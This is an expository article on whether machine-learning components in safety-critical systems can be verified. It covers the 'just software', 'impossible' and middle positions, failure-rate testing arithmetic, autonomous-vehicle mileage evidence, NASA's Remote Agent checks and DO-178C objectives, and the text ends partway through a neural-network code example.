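# Can AI in high-assurance systems be verified? The "just software" view, the "impossible" view and the methods between them

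## The two positions and what they disagree about

Verifying artificial intelligence in a high-assurance system means showing, before a machine-learned component goes into service, that it does what its users require. A high-assurance system is one whose failure could do so much harm that people demand strong evidence before they use it, such as a flight control computer, a car's emergency brake, a radiotherapy machine or a reactor's shutdown system. Engineers have an excellent safety record with some of these systems. The US National Academies' consensus study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who took one flight every day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Engineers developed the methods behind that record for hardware and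 for programs that people write line by line.

Machine learning has since taken over jobs that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as spotting pedestrians in a camera image. Engineers and regulators who ask whether they can trust the result get two blunt answers. The "just software" position is that AI is software, so the existing methods for verifying software will do. The "impossible" position is that nobody can verify an AI component to the level that high-assurance uses demand. These labels are descriptions, not names of schools of thought, and the writers who come closest to each position tend to concede something to the other side.

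### The vocabulary

Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means showing that those requirements are right for the intended use. A car that must "brake for any pedestrian taller than one metre" can pass verification and still hit a toddler shorter than that, because the requirement itself is wrong. Machine learning researchers confuse the distinction when they use "validation" to mean scoring a trained model on data kept out of its training. Mikkonen, Nurminen and colleagues point out in *Is Machine Learning Software Just Software* that this step is closer to what software engineers call verification.

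Verification needs a specification, a precise statement of what the component must do. For a conventional program, the classic specification consists of a condition ψ that holds before the program runs and a condition φ that must hold afterwards. The program is correct if, whenever it starts with ψ true, it finishes with φ true. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Goodloe calls requirements that engineers can refine to this level of precision "actionable specifications". Such a specification lets a tester tell a right output from a wrong one. It also makes formal verification possible, meaning a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody tested.

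Assurance is broader than either. It is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system is fit for its use, and it comes in degrees because no system is free of risk. The National Academies define risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and they consider a system safe once its risk falls below what society tolerates in that setting. An assurance claim therefore usually takes the form "this failure will happen no more than once in a million demands". Engineers commonly support it with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a given use.

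Certification is an official finding by an authority, such as an aviation regulator, that a product complies with the applicable rules. The authority relies on assurance evidence, but the rules also settle matters that have little to do with how well anyone understands the product. For example, the *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* from the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, notes that UK law treats AI medical devices as a subset of software medical devices. This classification only determines which regulations apply. It doesn't support the "just software" position, because it doesn't establish whether ordinary software checks would reveal a bad diagnosis.

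### What a trained network is

A learned component is a part of a system that got its behaviour from training on data, and it is usually a neural network. A network consists of many simple units, mostly arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function to give one output, which then feeds other units. Designers choose the layout, and a training algorithm sets the weights. The algorithm runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands or millions of times. In supervised learning, the most common kind in safety-critical proposals, each example has a label with the right answer, such as "pedestrian". Nobody writes down a rule for recognising a pedestrian, and whatever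 rule the network applies is spread across its weights, which number in the billions in the largest networks.

If engineers freeze the weights when training ends, the network is a fixed mathematical function, and the same input gives the same output. Some systems, including language models, deliberately add randomness when they pick an output. Other designs keep learning in service, and they are much harder to reason about because the system in use is no longer the one the engineers checked. Committees drafting a standard for AI in aircraft began by leaving these designs out. *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (Pai, 2023), a post to a system safety mailing list, described a first issue of the standard that covered only supervised learning done offline.

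A fixed function can still misbehave on inputs unlike those it was trained on, so engineers state an operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) adopts the car industry's version, which lists conditions such as geography, time of day, and the road and traffic features that must be present or absent. The National Academies use almost the same term for the conditions that the training data cover. A gap between the two is a practical hazard. For example, a driving system's stated domain may include rain when its training images contain hardly any, and the network's ordinary output may not reveal the mismatch.

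### The "just software" position

The "just software" position starts from the fact that a trained network runs as code on an ordinary processor. Mikkonen and colleagues write that internally "ML is just software", and they cite an estimate from Google's teaching material that the learned part makes up 5% or less of the code in a product built around it. Bugs in the rest of the code can also kill people, and the usual tools find them. The oldest clear statement of the premise is in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (2004). Menzies and Pecheur, who had spacecraft planners and diagnostic programs in mind, wrote there that "AI software is still software, albeit sometimes quite complex software", and inferred that methods for assessing normal software still apply.

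Their article warns that traditional testing falls short for complex AI because the range of situations is so much larger, and it offers techniques to "augment, not replace" the standard methods. Mikkonen and colleagues write that testers can treat the code that implements machine learning like any other code, but that the behaviour that comes from data is hard to test in the same way. Both papers support the premise of the "just software" position but not its conclusion that standard methods are enough.

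The conclusion does have defenders, in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post that the agency published in November 2024, argue that AI evaluation must sit inside the established framework for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating software. They take the supposed peculiarities of AI in turn and find each of them in older programs:

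- AI can hurt people, but so could the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s. It killed several patients through a race condition, an error in the order of operations that is hard to reproduce.
- AI must cope with inputs that nobody foresaw, but so must the software in automatic brakes, which meets slippery roads and unexpected pedestrians.
- AI is unpredictable, but a change of a byte or so in the input to NGINX, a popular web server, could once hand an attacker control of the whole machine. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, also rules out any general method for proving non-trivial properties of arbitrary programs.

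Spring and Bawa accept that methods need some adapting for AI, but see no difference "so large as to warrant a drastically different approach". Lai and Spring were more guarded in an earlier post from the same agency, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They called AI "a type of software system" and put standard security practice first, but granted that some assurance problems specific to AI would remain afterwards. Their example was an input that an attacker crafts to force a wrong classification.

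These parallels show that AI shares hazards and goals with conventional software, but they are much weaker evidence that it shares methods. Rice's theorem is an awkward example, because engineers of critical software work around it by writing deliberately restricted programs and checking them against written requirements. According to Goodloe, avionics practice forbids recursion and dynamic memory allocation to keep assurance tractable. A defender of the "just software" position would have to show that the same discipline, including the use of written requirements, carries over to trained components. Spring and Bawa do not attempt this. They discuss evaluation as an organised activity, with an emphasis on security, and leave technique to what they call the tactical level.

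The bluntest wording of the "just software" view comes from an opponent. In the workshop slides *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher (2021), a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, described the belief that analysing autonomous robots only requires applying existing approaches in a straightforward way: "Essentially, there's nothing new here!" Fisher named nobody who believes this, so the slides show how a critic sees the field, not how many people hold the view. Fisher objected that current certification practice often assumes a finite list of hazards that engineers can identify in advance and that stays the same for the life of the system. A machine that makes its own decisions in an uncertain environment breaks that assumption. Probabilistic models of the environment are also wrong by an unknown amount, and with a complex learned controller even a small modelling error can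 have a huge effect. Fisher also objected to the popular shortcut of letting the system act without restriction and attaching a monitor that flags bad behaviour. Leahy and colleagues give a reason to share that concern. A monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as they should, but it cannot by itself choose between braking earlier, avoiding hazardous roads and stopping altogether.

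### The "impossible" position

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has given the position its most general form. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) argues that a mathematical proof deserves only as much trust as whoever or whatever checked it. The checker could be faulty, so it needs its own checker, and so on without end. In practice the chain stops at a person, whose reasoning no one can verify. Confidence can therefore approach certainty but never reach it. Verifying software is a special case of checking proofs, so the same limit applies to all software, including AI. Yampolskiy also conjectures that capability trades off against control in AI: the more generally intelligent a system is, the less anyone can predict or verify it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) restates the argument and draws on David Jilk, who held that no general automated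 procedure can verify that an agent conforms absolutely to a given set of rules.

The "impossible" view depends largely on the words "absolutely" and "general". Yampolskiy says the regress applies to all of mathematics and all software, which would include the autopilots that regulators already approve. He concedes at the end of the same paper that probabilistic verification should give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". An engineer who needs a failure rate below one in a million doesn't need certainty, but would want to know how much that level of assurance costs.

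Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security who spent two decades in formal methods, argues from engineering practice instead. His argument in *Does current AI represent a dead end* starts from compositionality, the principle that engineers can understand a system from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Conventional verification depends on this principle because teams check modules separately, then rely on those results when they combine the modules. A large neural network has no internal parts whose separate functions relate to what the whole does, which has several consequences for verifying it.

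A neural network has no separate units to test, so it can only be tested as a whole, and it has far too many possible inputs to try them all. For ordinary code, testers handle this problem by measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the program their tests have exercised. This measure is meaningless for a network because every computation uses the entire system. If the system's outputs vary at random, one correct answer shows that it can respond correctly, but not how often it will. Retraining to repair one fault may introduce others anywhere, so earlier test results don't apply to the new version. Boiten concludes that professional responsibility rules out using current AI in any serious application.

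That argument is harder to dismiss than the regress because it depends on properties that conventional programs mostly lack. Boiten uses "current AI" to mean systems based on large neural networks, including most generative AI, and accepts them as components of limited scope where the surrounding system can reliably detect and manage their errors. This exception matters a great deal for aircraft and cars, where designers routinely surround unreliable parts with checks.

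Other writers share the worry about opacity but stop well short of Boiten's verdict. The ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation*, a report for Britain's nuclear safety regulator, observes that machine learning often makes it impossible to walk through a system's decisions easily. Yet the report's purpose was to work out how the technology could be used in nuclear facilities. The title of Fraunhofer ESK's *Artificial intelligence cannot be validated with conventional methods* rules out only conventional methods, so accepting it is consistent with rejecting the "impossible" position. The German institute does hold that formal methods cannot verify the quality of an AI's decisions, because something as small as a dirty sensor can change them unpredictably, but it also sells services in this field.

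### The middle position

The middle position is that verification is possible, within limits, but needs techniques that conventional software did not. The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* calls the job "Difficult, but not impossible". On this view, the definitions of verification and validation stay the same. Engineers treat the AI component as one subsystem among others and check its interfaces in the usual way, but they have to change how they obtain evidence about the component itself. *The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, holds that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

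Goodloe argues that the limits of verification depend on whether an actionable specification exists. Engineers already know how to build aircraft collision avoidance and fuel management by conventional means, so they can write down what a learned replacement must do, then test it, prove things about it or monitor it against that specification. Perception is harder to specify. A developer may have gigabytes of bird photographs, Goodloe remarks, but no clear way to write a specification of a hummingbird. When the only specification is a large data set, testers can hold back some examples and score the network on them, but they can offer at best a statistical argument about unseen inputs.

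Partial specifications lie between these cases. One is robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change the output in an unacceptable way. For a classifier N and a particular input x₀, the usual local version requires that N(x) = N(x₀) for every x within a distance δ of x₀. This is precise enough for a computer to check, which helps explain why so many researchers work on it. It is also weak, since a network that calls a lorry a cloud satisfies it if the label stays the same under every small change. Another option is to specify limits that the surrounding system must respect. A rule that keeps a learned autopilot inside a stated area is easy to write and monitor, whereas nobody can write a rule that checks at run time whether a classifier has correctly identified a Persian cat. Designers can build on such limits with runtime assurance, in which a simpler, verified monitor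 watches the component and switches to a safe fallback when needed. For perception itself, Goodloe hopes that mathematicians will learn to extract checkable regularities from the data, and classes that work as basic research.

*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) divides the problem differently. It argues that for autonomous software, unlike other critical software, analysts must establish why it chooses an action as well as what it does and when. It proposes putting the high-level choices in a separate program, a "rational agent", with explicit goals and an explicit store of information about the world. The agent moves among a limited number of discrete states, so a model checker, a tool that explores every possible execution, can confirm that it never selects an option that its own information marks as unsafe. This doesn't guarantee a safe outcome. If a learned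 camera system reports an empty road when a child is standing on it, the agent may choose correctly given its information and still drive into the child. The method makes the decision logic verifiable but does little to change Goodloe's assessment of perception.

Leahy and colleagues, writing for a working group of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, consider the whole autonomous system and explicitly leave out the verification of AI as such. They argue that new approaches are needed because the environment is uncertain and because a machine that makes its own decisions takes on legal, ethical and social duties. They also show how much work it takes to verify an ordinary requirement such as "fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight". Gathering enough road data to check that directly would mean running unverified vehicles for a long time, so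 engineers have to break it down into requirements on sensors, control and decisions, then verify that the breakdown is correct and complete. Fisher and Dennis also co-wrote this paper, so its agreement with their earlier work is not independent confirmation.

The National Academies gave the middle position its broadest endorsement. Their committee looked at cars, medical robots and power grids, and described knowledge as of the end of 2024. It found that integrating machine learning safely requires "a new engineering discipline" that draws on both machine learning and systems engineering. The committee compared the roughly 97% accuracy of the best image classifiers on a standard benchmark with an error rate of one in a billion, which it gave as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough, since many wrong labels would harm nobody, but no plausible correction closes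 a gap of seven orders of magnitude. The committee judged that existing machine learning methods could not close the gap alone, and that designers must reach the target through the whole system, with added sensors, fault detection, and components that report their own uncertainty reliably enough for the system to act on it. It was more cautious about general-purpose models, such as large language models, which developers train for many tasks rather than one stated function, and said that these fell short of safety standards.

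Much of this describes work still to be done. Goodloe separates the problems that can be solved soon from those that cannot, Leahy and colleagues make recommendations, and the National Academies committee lists research gaps. A sceptic like Boiten could accept nearly all of it and still object that a discipline that does not yet exist cannot be used to approve anything today.

### The decision

Some of the dispute disappears when each side says which AI it means. Yampolskiy's argument is about whether verification can give certainty, and it applies most strongly to general intelligence. Boiten's is about large networks, while Goodloe's best cases are narrow functions that engineers could already specify. The two sides still disagree about components like the pedestrian detector, which do important jobs that nobody can write rules for. For these components, people who hold the "just software"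 view have to explain what their tests would check against, and people who hold the "impossible" view have to explain why no combination of data, proof and surrounding safeguards could make dangerous failures rare enough.

Engineers and regulators have to decide whether a particular component may be used in a particular setting, and on what evidence. They can answer that case by case, without settling whether AI can be verified in general. The same detector might be acceptable as an extra warning to an attentive driver but unacceptable as the only thing that triggers the brakes, and it might be acceptable on a fenced mining road before it is acceptable in a city at night. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, therefore want assurance to aim at the safe use of AI rather than at "safe AI".

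## Setting the target: how reliable, and what testing can show

An engineer deciding whether to use a component first considers how much harm its failure could do, because more harmful failures must be rarer. In civil aviation, a failure condition is "catastrophic" if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and US regulators expect none in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) derive a maximum failure rate from that rule in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. A modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so catastrophic failures can occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

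The target is reasonable for a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if 1,000 aircraft each carried one system that met it, there would still be about one chance in ten of a catastrophic failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. The targets for less severe failures are looser. Rushby (2013), in *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, gives 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ per hour for the next three classes of severity.

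Nuclear engineers state the target for a reactor's protection system per demand, not per hour, because the system acts only when something else has gone wrong. For cars, people disagree about how safe is safe enough. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near enough, because the German public would not accept 320 deaths a year from driverless cars. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the real target may be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers, which is about as strict as aviation's. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that a laxer standard might let the cars improve sooner and save more lives overall, unless a bad crash turned the public against them.

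The aviation figure applies to aircraft systems, and DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, attaches no failure rate to the software itself. Instead, it sorts programs into levels by the severity of the failures they could contribute to and demands more checks at the higher levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the reason given for omitting guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics: the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Rushby calls the gap between the checks and a failure rate a conundrum. The checks assess whether the program is correct, and nobody has shown that doing more of them lowers the probability of failure by a known amount.

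### How long a failure-free test has to run

A software bug doesn't wear out like a bearing. The program fails every time the triggering circumstances arise, but those circumstances arrive more or less at random, so it makes sense to speak of a failure rate. Suppose that failures arrive at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of getting through t hours without one is then e^(−rt). If the true rate is r or worse, a failure-free run of t hours has at most that probability. Testers who want confidence C that the rate is below r therefore make the run long enough for such luck to have a probability of only 1 − C:

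e^(−rt) = 1 − C, which gives t = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the required test time is 3 divided by the target rate. A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years for one copy running continuously. A thousand copies would need 342 years. The table applies the formula to the rates Rushby lists.

| Failure condition | Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for one copy |
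|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |
| Severe major | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |

These figures are best cases. A single failure during the test raises the 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion, and if engineers then repair the fault, they have a new program, which may contain a new fault introduced by the repair. Testers also have to draw inputs at random from the conditions of real use, reproduce those conditions faithfully, and have a reliable way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. The same arithmetic limits what a held-out test set can show about a learned component, with images counted instead of hours. For the targets at the bottom of the table, though, testing is a practical way to support a claim, and the formula is the same whether a person or a training algorithm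 produced the program.

### Two papers from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli looked for a way to avoid these numbers for conventional software. Their target was ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. One copy of a system that just met this target would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing.

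One possible short cut was to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as testers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, a program that still failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair failed on fewer than one in a thousand after its sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to find. For five other programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns diminish because bugs that cause frequent failures are found first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

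Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others for every team. Testers also can't establish independence by experiment at the failure rates that matter. Versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours might fail together once in 10 million hours, and a test lasting a century would probably not reveal a joint failure.

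Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing is enough for the same target. Flight control software takes ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to it, and it wouldn't apply to a pedestrian detector that works on video.

Littlewood and Strigini asked how confident an observer should be in a system after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. If the observer started with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of a further t hours without failure should be t₀ / (t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, and the same holds for a billion. Some writers quote about 114,000 years of testing for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, instead of 342,000, because they are asking for even odds rather than 95%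 confidence. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody yet had a way to demonstrate such extreme reliability when a system depends on complex software.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their earlier message still held. They denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit, since the reliability anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the simulation and the method of judging its outputs could be trusted.

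### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they found that showing a rate of no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence, would take 275 million miles without a failure. The formula above gives the same answer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not supply enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

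Ten years later, Waymo's fleet of driverless taxis has nearly covered that distance. The company, which operates in several American cities, reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026, and *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives a later total of 271 million. Waymo's cars had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.23 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates were 0.71 and 3.91. These are the company's own comparisons, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

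Waymo's miles still don't amount to the test that Kalra and Paddock described. Waymo gathered them while carrying passengers, not before release. The formula assumes one unchanged system, but a company that updates its software spreads its miles over many versions. It also assumes no deaths, and Waymo's category of serious crashes combines deaths with injuries. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The record does show that road experience can settle whether a car injures people less often than human drivers do in the same places, but it can't settle the rate of much rarer events. If the target is 100 times fewer deaths than human drivers cause, the formula requires 27.5 billion miles, about a hundred times what Waymo has driven.

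### What prior evidence can add

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, quotes Strigini defending the RAND conclusion on one condition: that accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety. Engineers usually have more than that, and conservative Bayesian inference is a way to take it into account. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how it works. Engineers examine the design and construction of a system and arrive at a probability p that it contains no faults at all. If it does contain faults, they assume the failure rate q that is least favourable to them. After n hours without failure, the probability of a further t hours without failure is then at least the smallest value, over all q, of

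[p + (1 − p)e^(−q(n + t))] / [p + (1 − p)e^(−qn)]

Bloomfield and Rushby assume a 95% prior probability that the system has no faults, and say that n hours without failure then make another 10n failure-free hours likely. The probability works out to at least 96%. Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion would put the same probability at one in eleven.

This makes high targets look reachable. An aircraft type needs a billion safe hours over its life, but the few aircraft flying in the first year may need only 100,000, and supporting that claim would take 10,000 hours of testing. Each year's safe operation then supports the claim for the next, larger fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. It works only if future operation resembles the past, so engineers must account for software updates and changes in the environment. They must also accept that the first passengers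 face somewhat more risk than later ones.

But almost all of the assurance comes from the prior. Before any testing, a 95% probability of no faults already means at least a 95% chance of never failing. The test raises the guaranteed chance of no failure in the next 10n hours by about one percentage point. Littlewood and Strigini had similarly pointed out that someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million-hour figure before testing starts.

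A developer's track record could be one source of the 95%. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95% therefore takes 18 successes in a row. Each success must be a product that proved ultra-reliable in service, and few developers can document even one. Rushby, writing about aircraft software in 2013, could not say how much of its good record came from the checks in the standard and how much from the extensive testing that manufacturers also do.

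The prior is even harder to justify for a learned component. Nobody can be 95% sure that a classifier is free of faults when it has already mislabelled some of its test images. Engineers would have to make a narrower claim, such as that the network never makes a particular dangerous error, and then find reasons to believe it.

### How far 97% is from one in a billion

The National Academies committee contrasts image classifiers that are 97% accurate with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, but the two figures can't be compared directly because they have different units. The first, from a 2019 paper, is the share of images that a classifier labelled correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The second is a rate for a whole system, and the committee doesn't specify in its summary whether it is per hour, per demand or per decision.

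Converting both figures to hourly rates can widen the gap. A camera system that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 classifications an hour, and at 3% wrong that is 1,080 errors an hour. To stay within 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, the rest of the system could let only about one wrong label in a trillion lead to a catastrophe. But most wrong labels are harmless, a car sees the same pedestrian in many successive frames, and sorting photographs into categories is a different job from noticing that something is in the road. The 97% figure therefore can't show how dangerous a given detector would be, but it does show that a system can't reach the target by treating each label as reliable.

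The committee's remedy of adding radar, lidar and fault detection faces the problem that Knight and Leveson found, which is that failures may not be independent. If three detectors each missed 3% of pedestrians and their errors were independent, all three would miss the same pedestrian about 27 times in a million. But fog or an unusual posture may defeat several at once, so someone has to measure or bound how often they fail together before claiming the benefit.

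### What each position has to show

Testing, then, can't show that conventional flight software meets a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, yet regulators approve it and people fly safely. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) attribute this to engineers' understanding of how the software works and interacts with its surroundings. They report that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure to verify software against its requirements, although the methods are mostly code review, static analysis (automated inspection of the code without running it) and testing. Software-related accidents have come from faulty requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

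Littlewood and Strigini are less comfortable with this arrangement. They paraphrased the aviation position as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove that a system meets it, certifying by some other, insufficient method. The good safety record is a partial answer to that objection, but it accumulated after approval, and a new technology has no such record.

Defenders of the "just software" view therefore need to show that engineers can examine a trained network and gain something like the understanding they have of a flight control program. They can't rely on being able to test the network like any other program, because testing alone has never been enough to show that critical software is reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby think such understanding is seldom feasible for learned behaviour, and say that the remaining black-box methods, such as random testing,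 give very low confidence.

The limits of testing don't prove the "impossible" position either. The autopilots already in service also have far too many possible inputs to try, so Boiten's objection to neural networks applies equally to them. To rule out AI at the strictest targets, defenders of the position have to show that nothing else can provide the assurance that understanding provides for conventional software, whether a proof about the network, control over its training data, or a simpler device that overrules it.

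## Running the ordinary software checks on a neural network

If the "just software" position is right, engineers can run their usual checks on an AI component and learn as much about it as they would about any other program. NASA ran such checks in the 1990s on an AI system without a neural network, and the results are still the best evidence for the position.

### Remote Agent

In 1999 NASA let an AI system called Remote Agent run Deep Space One, a probe 60 million miles from Earth. Menzies and Pecheur describe its three parts: a planner that turned general goals into a schedule, an executive that turned the schedule into commands, and a diagnosis program that monitored the spacecraft's health. When Remote Agent first took control, it froze because two threads (strands of a program that run at the same time) in the executive had deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The deadlock required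 an unlikely coincidence of timing, which never occurred in the roughly 610 tests the team documented over a year of testing. Only 22 of those tests ran the complete flight software. Controllers restarted Remote Agent two days later, and it met all its objectives.

In 1997 a team at NASA's Ames Research Center had applied a stronger method, model checking, to parts of the executive. Their model checker, Spin, found five concurrency bugs, including one of exactly the same kind as the deadlock that later occurred in flight in another part of the executive. The checking took less than a week, but the team needed about six weeks to build by hand a model simple enough for Spin to handle.

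Model checking worked even better on Livingstone, the program that diagnoses faults from a written description of a device. The description covers each component's working and faulty modes, how commands change them and the resulting sensor readings. Pecheur and Simmons wrote a program that translates these descriptions into the language of another model checker, SMV. Engineers at Kennedy Space Center used it on a model of a plant for making rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. The model had about 10⁵⁰ states, but SMV could process it in under a minute, partly because every state could be reached within three steps. Feather and Smith used a simpler method for Remote Agent's planner. They loaded each finished plan into a database and turned the planner's constraints into queries, so that any plan that broke a constraint showed up as an anomaly.

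All of this depended on people having written down what the AI knew. In systems like Livingstone, the program directly executes the description that engineers read, so checking the description comes close to checking the system. Menzies and Pecheur acknowledged that a neural network has no such description. For systems that learn, they recommended mostly statistical checks, such as testing on data kept out of training and watching for unusual inputs. As a warning, they cited a learned model for estimating software costs, whose predictions correlated at 0.82 with the true figures in its training data but at less than 0.25 with figures from another project. NASA's successes therefore support the "just software" position for symbolic AI, but they don't show what happens when engineers run the usual checks on a trained network.

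### What the aviation standard requires

The aviation software standard, DO-178C, lists those checks in detail. Its levels run in decreasing order of severity from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. Developers must meet a set of objectives for each level from A to D, with the fewest at Level D.

At the stricter levels, developers write requirements in two tiers. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. Developers must also record links in both directions between requirements, code and tests. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that these links ensure the code fulfils every requirement and contains nothing extra.

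In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) worked out which objectives a trained network could meet. They treated training as a step before software development. Engineers write ordinary textual requirements, train a network to satisfy them, and hand over the network as the low-level requirements. Programmers then only have to implement its arithmetic faithfully. Aviation rules already allow a similar arrangement when engineers design a controller in a modelling tool and produce code from the model.

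The table shows how well developers can meet the main objectives under this arrangement. It also draws on *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw) and *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer). "Met emptily" means developers can meet the objective but learn almost nothing about the network's behaviour by doing so.

| What developers must show | What happens with a trained network | Result |
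|---|---|---|
| Requirements say what the software must do | Text covers the general function, but training data define the details | Partly met |
| Code implements the low-level requirements | The network itself is the low-level requirement, so correct arithmetic is enough | Met emptily |
| Requirements, design and code trace to one another | Nobody can say which requirement a given weight serves | Fails |
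| Tests exercise the structure of the code | Almost any input runs all of it | Met emptily |
| The software has no unintended function | Tracing and coverage normally reveal one, and neither works here | Fails |
| The software meets its time and memory limits | A typical network does the same amount of arithmetic for every input | Met on simple processors |
| The compiled program matches the design | Testers run both on the same inputs and compare outputs | Met |
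| Developers control versions and changes | Existing tools can track weights, data and settings | Met |

Some of these checks take considerable work to pass. Developers usually train a network on powerful machines and then convert it for a small flight computer, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this can introduce subtle differences unless developers control the conversion rigorously. Hardware can be a bigger obstacle. Luettig and colleagues point out that a network running on an existing flight computer needs no new hardware approval, but has limited memory and processing power. Specialised AI chips are faster, but their many cores and features make their timing hard to predict, and their makers are reluctant to disclose how they work. Conventional software running on these chips would face the same difficulties.

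Another way to fit a network into DO-178C would be to treat its weights as data. The standard has a category for files, such as configuration tables, that alter a program's behaviour without changing its code. But developers who use this category must verify all the behaviour a file's contents can produce. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for a small table of settings and impossible for the weights of a large network.

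### Full coverage from one input

Structural coverage is the clearest example of a check that a neural network can pass without the result being meaningful. For conventional software, testers write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests ran. Code that no test ran is a warning that the testers may have forgotten a case, a requirement may be missing, or the program may do something nobody asked for.

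The measure gets stricter with the level. Level C requires statement coverage, which means every statement has run at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, so every decision must have come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. If a decision combines several conditions, such as "gear up and altitude below 1,000 feet", testers must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

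The code for one layer of a common type of network looks like this:

```
for each unit i:
    sum = bias[i]
    for each input j:
        sum = sum + weight[i][j] * input[j]
    if sum > 0:
        output[i] = sum
    else:
        output[i] = 0
```

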